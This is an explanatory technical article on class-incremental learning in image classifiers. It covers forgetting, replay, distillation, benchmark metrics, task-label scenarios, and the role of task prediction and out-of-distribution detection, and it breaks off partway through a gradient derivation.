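# Class-incremental learning: disjoint classes, the bias toward recent tasks, and how benchmarks set the difficulty

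## What class-incremental learning requires of a model

Class-incremental learning is a machine learning problem in which a classifier, in most research a neural network that sorts images, learns classes in successive groups that do not overlap. After each group, it must choose among all the classes it has seen so far. For example, a network might first train on pictures of cats and dogs and later, without those pictures, on cows and horses. It must then identify an animal without being told which group the animal comes from, so it has to tell a cat from a cow even though it never trained on the two together. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022), which gives this example, describes telling apart classes that never appeared together as very challenging for deep networks, especially when storing old examples is not allowed.

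Retraining on all the data whenever new classes arrive would avoid the difficulty. The survey *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) lists reasons why this is not always possible. A robot may lack the storage, and the law may forbid a hospital from keeping patient data for long. Repeatedly training from scratch also takes a lot of computation.

### The formal problem

*iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) set three conditions for class-incremental learning, which most later work has kept. The learner must train from a stream in which different classes appear at different times. It must be able to provide a competitive classifier for all classes seen so far at any moment. Its memory and computation must stay bounded, or grow only very slowly, as classes accumulate. Without that last condition, a learner could store every image and retrain.

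Masana and colleagues number the tasks from 1 to $n$ and write each one as a pair, with no class in more than one task:

$$(C^t, D^t) \ \text{ for } t = 1, \dots, n, \qquad C^i \cap C^j = \emptyset \ \text{ whenever } i \neq j$$

A task is a group of classes, $C^t$, and its training data, $D^t$, available together for one training stage. $D^t$ consists of pairs $(x, y)$ of an image and its correct class. During task $t$, the model trains on $D^t$ alone or, if the experiment allows it, on $D^t$ plus an exemplar memory, a small store of examples (exemplars) from earlier tasks. After task $t$, the model is tested on every class in $C^1 \cup \dots \cup C^t$ without a task label, which is any information about which task an image belongs to.

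*Class-Incremental Learning*, a later survey by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), defines the goal as minimizing expected error over the data of all tasks so far. The model is therefore judged on data from every task but has access only to data from the newest one. Every method needs some substitute for the missing data.

### Features, logits and the loss

The networks in question have two parts. The feature extractor $f$ turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, its features. The classifier head, which is the last layer, holds a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each class $k$, and computes from the features one score per class, the logit:

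$$o_k(x) = w_k^{\top} f(x) + b_k$$

The prediction is the class with the highest logit. New classes need new weight vectors, so the head usually grows with each task. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias instead gave the head an output for every class from the start, and found that this made little difference in their experiments.

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With $N^t$ classes seen up to task $t$, class $k$ receives

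$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(o_k(x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N^t} \exp(o_j(x))}$$

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$$

Suppose the logits for cat, dog, cow and horse are 2, 1, 0 and 0. Softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The loss is 0.49 if the picture shows a cat and 2.49 if it shows a cow. All classes share one denominator, so one class can gain probability only when others lose it.

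### Forgetting, replay and distillation

Catastrophic forgetting is the rapid and drastic loss of what a network has learned when it trains on something new. Experiments in 1989 and 1990 showed that some researchers in the 1980s had been wrong to expect only mild forgetting, on the grounds that many small changes to the weights might cancel out (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*). Protecting a network against forgetting tends to make it worse at learning new things, a tension called the stability-plasticity trade-off.

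Masana and colleagues name four causes of forgetting in the class-incremental setting. Two are weight drift, in which the weights that served old tasks change while the network trains on a new one, and activation drift, in which the network's internal activations change as a result. Both also affect networks that receive a task label at test time. The other two, inter-task confusion and task-recency bias, harm performance only when the task label is missing. Inter-task confusion is the failure to separate classes from different tasks because the network was never trained to tell them apart. For example, features that distinguish cats from dogs may not distinguish cats from cows. Task-recency bias is the tendency to assign examples to the classes of the most recently learned task.

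Replay and distillation are the techniques that the remedies use most often. In replay, the model trains on the exemplars together with the current task's data, so it sees cats and cows in the same training run, though only a few stored cats. The memory either has a fixed size or grows with the number of classes. A fixed memory of 2,000 images, shared equally among the classes, holds 200 exemplars per class after ten classes and only 20 per class after a hundred. A growing memory keeps the same number per class throughout, often 20, so it takes up more space with every task.

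Distillation means training a model to reproduce the outputs of an earlier model. The learner keeps a frozen copy of the network as it stood before the current task and passes each training image through both versions. It then adds to the cross-entropy loss a second term, which in one common form reads

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{N^{t-1}} q_k^{\text{old}}(x) \log q_k(x)$$

Here $q_k^{\text{old}}$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities that the old copy and the current network give to old class $k$, each computed over the old classes only. The term is smallest when these probabilities match. It needs no stored images because the pictures of cows and horses can serve as inputs. For each picture of a cow, the current network is trained to give "cat" the same probability as the old copy did. But the term compares only old classes with one another, so it doesn't directly train the network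 to tell a cat from a cow. Many methods, including iCaRL, combine distillation with replay.

### Benchmarks and baselines

Most benchmarks divide an existing image collection into tasks by class. Split MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits in MNIST, which has 60,000 small greyscale training images, into five tasks of two digits. Split CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of everyday objects, with 500 training and 100 test images per class, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. Researchers usually divide it into ten tasks of ten classes, though Rebuffi and colleagues also used tasks of 2, 5, 20 or 50 classes. For larger images, they used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They divided the full collection into ten tasks of 100 classes, and a 100-class version into tasks of ten. Researchers often call the smaller version ImageNet-Subset.

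The choice of benchmarks has since changed. The four standard benchmarks in *SR²-LoRA* (2026) are CIFAR-100, ImageNet-R (drawings, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet classes), CUB-200 (200 kinds of birds) and ImageNet-A (photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong). Masana and colleagues admitted only networks trained from scratch, reasoning that pretraining on a large labelled dataset can favour some classes over others, but current work usually starts with a vision transformer, a type of image network, already trained on ImageNet. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (2026), for instance, tests such a network on ImageNet-R, whose classes all come from ImageNet. The network has therefore already been trained on photographs of these classes, so accuracies from such experiments are not comparable with those of networks trained from scratch.

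A method can be expected to score between two baselines. The lower baseline, finetuning, trains on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting. The upper baseline, joint training, uses the data from all tasks at once. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias measured accuracies of 19.89% for finetuning and 98.17% for joint training on Split MNIST, and 7.71% and 49.78% on Split CIFAR-100. A network that recognised only the last two digits, almost perfectly, would score about 20% on Split MNIST, so the finetuned network probably retained only the last task. Rebuffi and colleagues observed this directly on CIFAR-100, where every label the finetuned network gave came from the last group of classes.

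The upper baseline depends heavily on the network. With joint training on CIFAR-100, Rebuffi and colleagues reached 68.6% accuracy, while van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias reached 49.78%. The second group pretrained their network's convolutional layers, which make up most of its feature extractor, on a different dataset and then froze them. An accuracy of 45% would therefore be close to the upper baseline in the second study but far below it in the first.

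Experiments also differ in how many times the learner may see each example. In the offline variant, which most of the literature uses, the learner goes over a task's data many times before moving on; Rebuffi and colleagues made 70 passes on CIFAR-100. In the online variant, it sees each example once, apart from those it stores. Some researchers also present images one at a time. Van de Ven, Li and Tolias (2021), in *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers*, point out that such limits concern how efficiently an algorithm uses its data and how well it copes with noisy updates. The word "online" often also refers to streams without marked boundaries between tasks, which is a separate condition.

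### Final and average incremental accuracy

Let $a_{t,k}$ be the accuracy on test images of task $k$ after training through task $t$, with all classes seen so far as possible answers. If the tasks have equally many classes and test images, the accuracy over all classes at that stage is the plain mean

$$A_t = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{k=1}^{t} a_{t,k}$$

Final accuracy is $A_n$, the value after the last task. Rebuffi and colleagues introduced the term "average incremental accuracy" for the mean of $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_n$. The table shows how to calculate both, using invented figures for three tasks of two classes each.

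| After training on | Cats, dogs | Cows, horses | Foxes, goats | All classes so far ($A_t$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90% | – | – | 90% |
| Task 2 | 60% | 88% | – | 74% |
| Task 3 | 42% | 51% | 87% | 60% |

The final accuracy is 60%. The average incremental accuracy is (90 + 74 + 60) / 3, or 74.7%. The average is higher because the early stages, with few classes to choose from and little to forget, count as much as the last. Where tasks differ in size, each should be weighted by its number of classes, as in the formulas of *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026).

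Average incremental accuracy can be much higher than accuracy after the last task. On CIFAR-100 in tasks of 20 classes, with 2,000 exemplars, Rebuffi and colleagues reported an average incremental accuracy of 67.2% for iCaRL. Masana and colleagues reimplemented the method with the same division and memory size and reported 43.5% after the last task. Differences in the implementation may account for some of the gap, but the two numbers also measure different quantities. These are easy to confuse because many recent papers shorten average incremental accuracy to "average accuracy", the name Masana and colleagues use for $A_t$.

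Neither figure shows which tasks the errors come from. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi give the example of a model that scores 0% on the first task, which it has forgotten, and 100% on the second. Its average is the same as that of a rigid model that scores 100% on the first task and 0% on the second because it has learned nothing new.

### Why the usual forgetting measure misleads

To separate these cases, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed a measure of forgetting that many papers still report. For each earlier task it takes the best accuracy the model ever had on that task and subtracts the present accuracy, then averages over the earlier tasks:

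$$F_t = \frac{1}{t-1} \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} \left( \max_{k \le l < t} a_{l,k} - a_{t,k} \right)$$

In the table, accuracy has dropped from 90% to 42% on cats and dogs and from 88% to 51% on cows and horses, so $F_3$ is (48 + 37) / 2, or 42.5 percentage points.

The subtraction compares accuracies measured with different numbers of possible classes. When the network scored 90% on cats and dogs, it was choosing between two classes, and guessing would have got half the images right. By the third stage it was choosing among six, and guessing would have got a sixth right. Some dogs look like foxes, so once "fox" is a possible answer, a network will get some of those dogs wrong even if it has forgotten nothing. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2019) made this objection early, in *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization*, using two easily confused classes, the second of which arrives later.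 Their measure counts the old-class images that a jointly trained network assigns to old classes but the incremental model assigns to new ones. Masana and colleagues share the objection and rely on accuracy instead.

Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, tried to show how much the growing set of possible answers contributes to measured forgetting. After each later task, they tested the model on the classes of tasks 1 to $k$ and allowed only those classes as answers, so the set of answers stayed the same as training continued. They then recorded how far this accuracy fell below its best value, a measure they call cumulative forgetting. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, a network with replay from 20 exemplars per class and a short rebalancing of its head after each task had 28.8 points of forgetting by the usual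 measure and 0.4 by theirs. They concluded that forgetting is not the main cause of low accuracy in this setting.

The usual measure clearly overstates forgetting, but the figure of 0.4 also needs some care. With five exemplars per class, cumulative forgetting was only 1.6 points, yet the network's final accuracy was 19.1%, against 66.8% for the same procedure with all old data in memory. Cumulative forgetting restricts the answers to old classes, so it excludes every error in which an old image is assigned to a newer class, whatever the cause. It can therefore stay near zero in a network that separates old classes from new ones very badly. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* still reports a class-weighted version of the usual measure. Such figures can help compare methods on an identical sequence of tasks, but they do not measure how much knowledge a network has lost.

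## What changes when the task label is withheld

A sequence of tasks can be easy or very hard for the same network, depending on whether the network receives a task label at test time. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias describe three scenarios, which differ in whether the model receives a task label with each test image and, if it doesn't, whether it must infer the task. They write each scenario as a function that the model must learn, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible inputs, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of task labels, and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of answers within a task, such as "first class" and "second class".

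The table applies the scenarios to Split MNIST, where the first task contains the digits 0 and 1, the second contains 2 and 3, and so on. The test image is a handwritten 2.

| Scenario | Function to learn | Question about the image | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | $\mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{C} \to \mathcal{Y}$ | This image belongs to the second task. Is it the first or the second digit of that task? | 2 |
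| Domain-incremental | $\mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$ | Is it the first digit of its task (0, 2, 4, 6 or 8) or the second (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9)? | 2 |
| Class-incremental | $\mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{C} \times \mathcal{Y}$ | Which digit is it? | 10 |

In task-incremental learning, the model is given the task label, so the answer "first digit" is enough to identify a 2, and the model never has to tell a 2 from a 7. In domain-incremental learning, the model isn't given the label but doesn't need it, because "first digit" is correct for a 0 as well as for a 2. In class-incremental learning, the model must get both the task and the digit's position within it right. Most networks map the image directly to one of the ten digits, and a network that answers "2" has also chosen the second task.

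Learning several musical instruments is task-incremental, since the player always knows which instrument they are playing. Learning to drive in different kinds of weather is domain-incremental.

Many papers classify experiments as "multi-headed" or "single-headed" instead of by scenario. A multi-headed network has separate outputs for each task and typically uses the task label to select among them. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) explains that this distinction concerns the layout of the network, whereas the scenarios concern what information the model receives and what it must predict at test time. A single-headed network can still use the task label elsewhere, for example to switch off some of its hidden units. Domain-incremental and class-incremental experiments can also both use a single head, so the term doesn't distinguish between them.

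The same dataset can be used in more than one scenario. In permuted MNIST, every task contains all ten digits but shuffles the pixels differently. The problem is domain-incremental if the model only has to identify the digit, and class-incremental if it also has to identify the shuffle.

### The same methods in all three scenarios

To measure how much the scenario matters, van de Ven and colleagues ran the same methods on Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100 in each scenario. They randomly divided the classes among the tasks anew for each run and averaged the results over 20 runs for MNIST and ten for CIFAR-100. As far as possible, the methods used the same basic network, with two hidden layers of 400 units for MNIST and, for CIFAR-100, two layers of 2,000 units on top of the frozen convolutional layers. The output layer depended on the scenario. With the task label, each task had its own outputs.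 Without it, the network had one output per class in class-incremental learning and, in domain-incremental learning, a single set of two outputs (ten for CIFAR-100) shared by all tasks.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), one of the methods, discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. For each earlier task it adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \,(\theta_i - \hat{\theta}_i)^2$$

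Here $\theta_i$ is the current value of a weight, $\hat{\theta}_i$ is its value at the end of the earlier task, $F_i$ is an estimate of its importance for that task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) uses the current task's images as inputs for distillation. Experience replay, the simplest form of replay, had 100 exemplars per class, which is a fifth of the training data on CIFAR-100. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

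| Method | MNIST, task-incr. | MNIST, domain-incr. | MNIST, class-incr. | CIFAR-100, task-incr. | CIFAR-100, domain-incr. | CIFAR-100, class-incr. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 84.32 | 60.13 | 19.89 | 61.43 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
| EWC | 99.06 | 63.03 | 20.64 | 76.34 | 21.65 | 8.24 |
| LwF | 99.60 | 71.18 | 21.89 | 78.59 | 29.45 | 25.57 |
| Experience replay | 98.98 | 93.75 | 88.79 | 76.43 | 39.00 | 37.57 |
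| Separate networks | 99.57 | – | – | 76.83 | – | – |
| Joint training | 99.67 | 98.59 | 98.17 | 78.78 | 46.85 | 49.78 |

EWC's accuracy is within a point of joint training on Split MNIST and within three points on Split CIFAR-100 when the task label is given. Without the label, EWC is less than a point better than finetuning on both benchmarks. Synaptic Intelligence, which also protects important weights, fails in the same way, with 21.20% accuracy on Split MNIST and 8.10% on Split CIFAR-100.

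The ranking of the methods also changes. On Split CIFAR-100 with the task label, LwF is slightly better than experience replay and almost equals joint training. Without the label, LwF is 12 points worse than experience replay. Results from task-incremental experiments are therefore a poor guide to which method will work in class-incremental learning.

Van de Ven and colleagues hypothesize that penalties on change cannot solve the class-incremental problem alone because, unlike replay, they do not reduce inter-task confusion. This fits their figures well, but a network with a strong task-recency bias would also fail, even if its features separated the classes.

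Storing exemplars is not enough if the method makes little use of them. A-GEM stored the same 100 exemplars per class as experience replay, but used them only to block weight updates that would raise the loss on old examples. On Split CIFAR-100, A-GEM reached 73.30% with the task label. Without it, A-GEM reached 20.38% and experience replay reached 37.57%.

Even finetuning reaches 61.43% accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 when the task label narrows the choice to ten classes, where guessing would give 10%. A network that almost never predicts an old class without the label can still retain much of the information needed to tell the old classes apart.

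### How much of the drop comes from a harder question

Joint training has no earlier task to forget, but its accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 also falls, from 78.78% with the task label to 49.78% without it. This 29-point drop comes from having to choose among 100 classes instead of ten, rather than from learning in sequence.

EWC loses 68 points on the same benchmark. About 29 of those points reflect the harder question, and the other 39 come from learning the tasks one after another. These figures are approximate because a network trained in sequence and one trained jointly don't fail on the same images. Split MNIST is a simpler benchmark but shows the effect of learning in sequence more clearly. EWC loses 78 points there and joint training loses only 1.5, so almost all of EWC's drop comes from learning in sequence.

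A task label helps because the model doesn't need to tell the classes of one task from those of another. The domain-incremental results suggest that the number of possible answers is not what matters. In that scenario, the jointly trained network has only ten possible answers on Split CIFAR-100, as many as with the task label, yet it scores 46.85%, slightly less than with 100 answers. Each of the ten answers covers ten unrelated classes, one from each task, so the network probably has to recognise the individual classes anyway.

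Masana and colleagues measured the effect by training a network from scratch on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, without exemplars. The table shows accuracy on all tasks learned so far at several points in the sequence, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Task label given? | After 2 tasks | After 5 tasks | After 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | yes | 59.8 | 49.8 | 38.3 |
| Finetuning | no | 38.2 | 18.6 | 10.1 |
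| EWC | yes | 61.5 | 60.2 | 56.7 |
| EWC | no | 39.8 | 21.9 | 13.1 |
| LwF | yes | 72.0 | 76.7 | 76.6 |
| LwF | no | 55.4 | 41.6 | 30.2 |

With the task label, LwF always chooses among ten classes, and it performs better after ten tasks than after two. Without the label, the number of classes to choose from rises from 20 after two tasks to 100 after ten, and accuracy falls from 55.4% to 30.2%. The accuracy gap between the two settings therefore grows from about 17 points to 46.

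With the task label, EWC reaches only 56.7% in the experiments of Masana and colleagues, about 20 points lower than in those of van de Ven and colleagues. A likely reason is that van de Ven and colleagues froze the convolutional layers, so most of the feature extractor could not drift, whereas Masana and colleagues let the entire network change. EWC therefore does not reliably prevent forgetting, even when the label is available.

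### Why task-incremental learning is not trivial

Results like these have led some researchers to call task-incremental learning easy and to argue that the field should stop assuming task labels at test time. Van de Ven and colleagues reply that it looks easy because the usual lower baseline is too low. A model that always knows the task can use a separate network for each one, so training on a new task doesn't change the old networks and cannot cause forgetting.

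This baseline divided the available weights equally among the tasks, giving each task its own small network. On Split MNIST, each network had two layers of 100 units, whereas the other methods shared one network with two layers of 400. On Split CIFAR-100, each had two layers of 400 units on top of the common frozen layers. The separate networks scored 99.57% on Split MNIST and 76.83% on Split CIFAR-100. EWC and experience replay scored lower on both, as did most of the methods in the study.

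Only LwF and brain-inspired replay did better than the separate networks on both benchmarks. Brain-inspired replay trains a generative model to produce features of old classes and replays those features. On Split MNIST, the two methods' margins were no more than 0.04 points, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements. On Split CIFAR-100, LwF scored 78.59% and brain-inspired replay scored 79.14%, about two points above the separate networks.

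To beat a separate network for each task, a method must use what it learned in one task to do better on another. This transfer is difficult, and a high score with the task label doesn't show that a method has achieved it. Transfer and efficient use of weights are the appropriate goals for task-incremental learning. In class-incremental learning, where the task label is withheld, separate networks are of no use without a way to choose among them.

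### Within-task prediction and task prediction

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, express this additional requirement as a product of probabilities. For an image $x$ and a class $y$ that belongs to task $k$,

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x, k) \; P(k \mid x)$$

The factor $P(y \mid x, k)$, called within-task prediction, is the probability of the class once the task is known. Task-incremental learning requires only this factor. The factor $P(k \mid x)$, called task prediction, is the probability that the image belongs to task $k$.

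The formula follows from elementary probability. The probability of class $y$ is the sum, over all tasks, of the probability of the task times the probability of $y$ within that task. Since $y$ belongs to only one task, the terms for all other tasks are zero.

Kim and colleagues assume that no input belongs to two classes of the same task or to two tasks. This is stricter than requiring that tasks have different classes. A photograph of a cat sitting on a cow would violate the assumption, as would a "dog" class in one task and an "animal" class in another. If dogs reappear in a later batch of data, the theory still applies, because the new pictures count as more training data for the task that introduced dogs.

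A network with a single softmax over all classes makes both predictions without any special design. Let $C^k$ be the classes of task $k$, and multiply and divide the softmax formula by the same sum:

$$\frac{\exp(o_y)}{\sum_{j} \exp(o_j)} = \frac{\exp(o_y)}{\sum_{j \in C^k} \exp(o_j)} \times \frac{\sum_{j \in C^k} \exp(o_j)}{\sum_{j} \exp(o_j)}$$

The first fraction on the right is a softmax over the task's own classes, and the second is this task's share of the total.

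Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum of cross-entropy losses:

$$-\log P(y \mid x) = -\log P(y \mid x, k) - \log P(k \mid x)$$

In the earlier example, the first task contained cats and dogs, the second contained cows and horses, and the logits for cat, dog, cow and horse were 2, 1, 0 and 0. The network gives the first task a probability of 0.835 and the second 0.165. If the picture shows a cow, the probability of "cow" within the second task is 0.5, because cow and horse have equal logits. Multiplying 0.165 by 0.5 gives "cow" an overall probability of 0.083. The task-prediction loss is 1.80 and the within-task loss is 0.69, which add up to the loss of 2.49 calculated before.

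If the network learned to separate cows from horses perfectly but still gave the second task a probability of only 0.165, the probability of "cow" would rise to 0.165. "Cat" would remain at 0.61, so the network would still give the wrong answer. Most of the possible improvement for this picture would come from predicting the task better.

Kim and colleagues prove that if the within-task loss is at most $\varepsilon$ and the task-prediction loss is at most $\delta$, the class-incremental loss is at most $\varepsilon + \delta$. Their proof shows that the class-incremental loss is exactly the sum of the other two. Because neither of those can be negative, a class-incremental loss of at most $\eta$ requires each of them to be at most $\eta$. Good within-task prediction and good task prediction are therefore each necessary for a low class-incremental loss, and together they are sufficient.

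This is a statement about a finished model, whatever method produced it. It does not explain why a network forgets or, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, how to train one that predicts tasks well. It also concerns cross-entropy, which is related to accuracy but can change while accuracy stays the same.

### The link to out-of-distribution detection

Predicting the task is difficult because the model learns each task without the data from the others. It can, however, learn what the images of one task look like and flag inputs that belong to none of that task's classes, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Pictures of cows, for example, are out of distribution for a network trained on cats and dogs.

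Kim and colleagues prove that task prediction and this kind of detection limit each other. Suppose each task $k$ has a detector that estimates the probability $d_k(x)$ that an image $x$ belongs to the task. The detector's loss is $-\log d_k(x)$ if the image does belong and $-\log(1 - d_k(x))$ if it doesn't.

Good task prediction provides good detectors, because each detector can use the predicted probability of its own task. If the correct task receives a probability of 0.9, the probabilities of the other tasks sum to 0.1, so none of their detectors can be far wrong. No detector's loss exceeds the task-prediction loss.

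In the other direction, dividing each detector's output by the sum of all outputs gives task probabilities:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{d_k(x)}{\sum_j d_j(x)}$$

If the detectors' losses are at most $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T$ and the image belongs to task $k$, the task-prediction loss is at most

$$e^{\delta_k} \sum_{j=1}^{T} \left(1 - e^{-\delta_j}\right)$$

This approaches zero as all the detectors' losses approach zero. Adding the within-task loss gives a bound on the class-incremental loss.

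The bound becomes weaker as tasks accumulate. If the correct detector outputs 0.95 and each of the others outputs 0.05, every detector has a loss of 0.051. The correct task then receives a probability of 0.95 with two tasks, 0.95 / (0.95 + 9 × 0.05) = 0.68 with ten, and 0.16 with 100. With ten tasks, the actual loss is 0.39 and the bound is 0.53. The correct task still has the highest probability in each case, so accuracy need not suffer. But small errors by many detectors can add up to a large loss, so a method would need better detectors to keep its loss constant over a longer sequence.

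### Testing the link

Kim and colleagues tested the theory by adding better detection to methods designed for task-incremental learning. One of these, HAT, learns masks that protect the parts of the network important for earlier tasks. Another, SupSup, finds a separate subnetwork for each task within a fixed set of weights. Both almost eliminate forgetting within a task but do poorly when they must choose among all classes. The researchers replaced the training procedure for each task with CSI, a detection method that treats rotated copies of the training images as examples of unfamiliar input. They compared it with ODIN, a weaker detection method that only adjusts a trained network's inputs and outputs.

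The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures detection. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image from a task scores higher on that task than a randomly chosen image from another task. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, replacing ODIN with CSI raised HAT's AUC from 77.8% to 84.5% and its final accuracy from 41.2% to 63.3%. The same change raised SupSup's AUC from 80.6% to 86.8% and its accuracy from 46.7% to 65.1%. HAT and SupSup with CSI stored no exemplars, while the best replay method in the comparison, a variant of Dark Experience Replay, stored 2,000 and reached 53.7% accuracy.

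CSI also improves within-task prediction, so these gains don't come from detection alone. The accuracies that Kim and colleagues report let us roughly separate the two effects. The network chooses the highest output over all tasks, so if it classifies an image correctly without the task label, it would also do so with the label. Dividing the class-incremental accuracy by the task-incremental accuracy therefore gives the share of images classified correctly with the label for which the correct task also has the highest output.

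| Method | Accuracy with task label | Share for which the correct task wins | Accuracy without task label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 84.0% | 49% | 41.1% |
| HAT with CSI | 92.0% | 69% | 63.3% |

If within-task accuracy had improved but the share of examples assigned to the correct task had stayed at 49%, accuracy without the label would have reached about 45%. Roughly four of the 22 points gained therefore come from better within-task prediction and the rest from better choice of the task, as expected from the theory.

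Kim and colleagues applied ODIN to nine existing methods without retraining them. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, accuracy and AUC rose or fell together for every method except LwF. LwF had the highest AUC of all, 88.3%, but an accuracy of only 45.3%. ODIN lowered its AUC to 87.1% but raised its accuracy to 51.8%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to LwF's strong bias toward later tasks, which ODIN happened to reduce.

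The exception points to a limit of AUC, which compares different images by their scores on a single task. A classifier instead compares the scores of different tasks for a single image. If the latest task gives high scores to everything, each task may still rank its own images above those from other tasks, but the classifier will choose the latest task too often. Good detectors therefore help only if their outputs are on a common scale. When Kim and colleagues rescaled each task's outputs using a small exemplar memory, HAT with CSI improved from 63.3% to 65.2% on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, and from 45.7% to 51.7% in five tasks on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

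Continual training can itself damage detection. *TOOD* (2026) proposes a correction for detection scores that worsen as a model learns more tasks, and reports the largest benefits where the scale of the logits had drifted severely. The experiments use only the class-incremental scenario, on the grounds that it strains detection the most.

### Methods that predict the task

Training can help put scores from different tasks on a common scale. *Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives each task its own classifier head with an extra "unknown" class. Each new head trains with exemplars from earlier tasks labelled "unknown". At test time, the image goes through every head, and the head that gives "unknown" the lowest probability makes the prediction.

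This alone would treat the heads unequally, since the first head trains before any other task exists and the last trains with exemplars from all the earlier tasks. The researchers therefore retrain all the heads on a balanced exemplar memory after each task. With 2,000 exemplars, the method had a final accuracy of 69.59% on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. This figure is not comparable with the 63.3% of HAT with CSI, because the method started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and HAT with CSI used no pretraining.

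Exemplars may not be necessary for choosing among task-specific heads. Gupta, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained each head only on its own task and compared several detection scores for choosing among the heads. With the best of these scores, their method, BUILD, reached 73.47% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. MORE, an earlier method that trains its heads with 2,000 exemplars, reached 70.40%, and a simpler version of it reached 71.78%. With 20 tasks, BUILD came last at 68.98%, behind MORE at 69.94% and the simpler version at 70.26%. BUILD therefore roughly matches the methods that use exemplars. All three used a network pretrained on ImageNet without the 389 classes most similar to those in CIFAR, which makes the comparison fairer than most with pretrained networks.

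The choice of score mattered far more than the exemplars. With a score that combined softmax probabilities with the distance from the nearest class mean, MORE reached the 70.40% given above. With an energy score, which depends on the absolute size of the logits, the same trained network reached 4.70%, probably because the logits of different heads were on different scales. BUILD was less sensitive to the choice, and its averages over four detectors ranged from about 60% to 72% across scores.

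Gupta and colleagues also distinguish two easily confused uses of detection. Detection can help find the right task for an image that is foreign to one task but belongs to another. It can also identify images that belong to no class the system has learned, which the system should decline to classify. A score that works for one use may not work for the other.

A more recent method leaves the network and its heads unchanged and corrects the choice of head. In *Distribution-Conditioned Task Routing for Class-Incremental Learning*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start from a pretrained vision transformer. For each task, they add a small trainable update to its weights and a new head, and freeze the earlier updates and heads. At test time, all the heads receive features from the same final network. On five image collections, giving this model the task label corrected about 80% of its errors on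 average. The network and images were the same with and without the label, so any damage to the features from later training was present in both cases.

They first tested whether the heads' logits were merely on different scales. Standardising each head's highest logit, using its mean and spread on the head's own training images, changed accuracy by between −0.79 and +0.35 points. Scale differences were evidently not the main problem in this model, though they were in some of the others. Each head had learned to separate its own classes but not how to respond to images from other tasks.

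Their method, Feature Distribution Calibration, therefore stores statistics about the features of each task's training images and adjusts the heads' scores in three ways:

- It finds the directions in which a task's features vary most, enough to cover 75% of their variance, and halves the influence of all other directions on that task's logits. Foreign images tend to gain undeserved score from these little-used directions.
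- It measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the task's main directions. The score falls if the amount is more typical of foreign images than of the task's own.
- It compares the features with the mean of each class in the task and raises the score if the closest mean is unusually near.

None of this requires exemplars or further training. Final accuracy rose from 84.34% to 88.62% on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, and from 73.55% to 84.44% on CUB-200.

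Xu and colleagues then applied the corrections to eight other methods on the same five collections and report that accuracy improved in all 40 combinations, by an average of 4.39 points. The improvement was this consistent partly because, for each method, they kept only the components that had helped on every collection when used alone. With all components used in every method, accuracy improved in 35 of the 40 combinations and the average gain was 4.45 points, so the overall benefit doesn't depend on this selection. All runs used one fixed class order. Even after correction, accuracy remained well below what the same networks achieved with the task label.

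## Why training on new classes pushes old ones down

Networks choose the wrong task partly because of the loss they train with. Suppose a network has learned to classify cats and dogs and now trains on cows and horses, with no exemplar memory. None of the training images in this stage are labeled "cat", so the network can always lower its loss by making "cat" less likely.

### The gradient on each logit

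With the softmax formula written out, the cross-entropy loss for an image whose correct class is $y$ becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -o_y + \log \sum_j \exp(o_j)$$

The derivative with respect to a logit $o_k$ has two parts. The term $-o_y$ contributes −1 if $k$ is the correct class and 0 otherwise. The logarithm contributes $\exp(o_k)$ divided by the sum, which is $p_k$. Together they give

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

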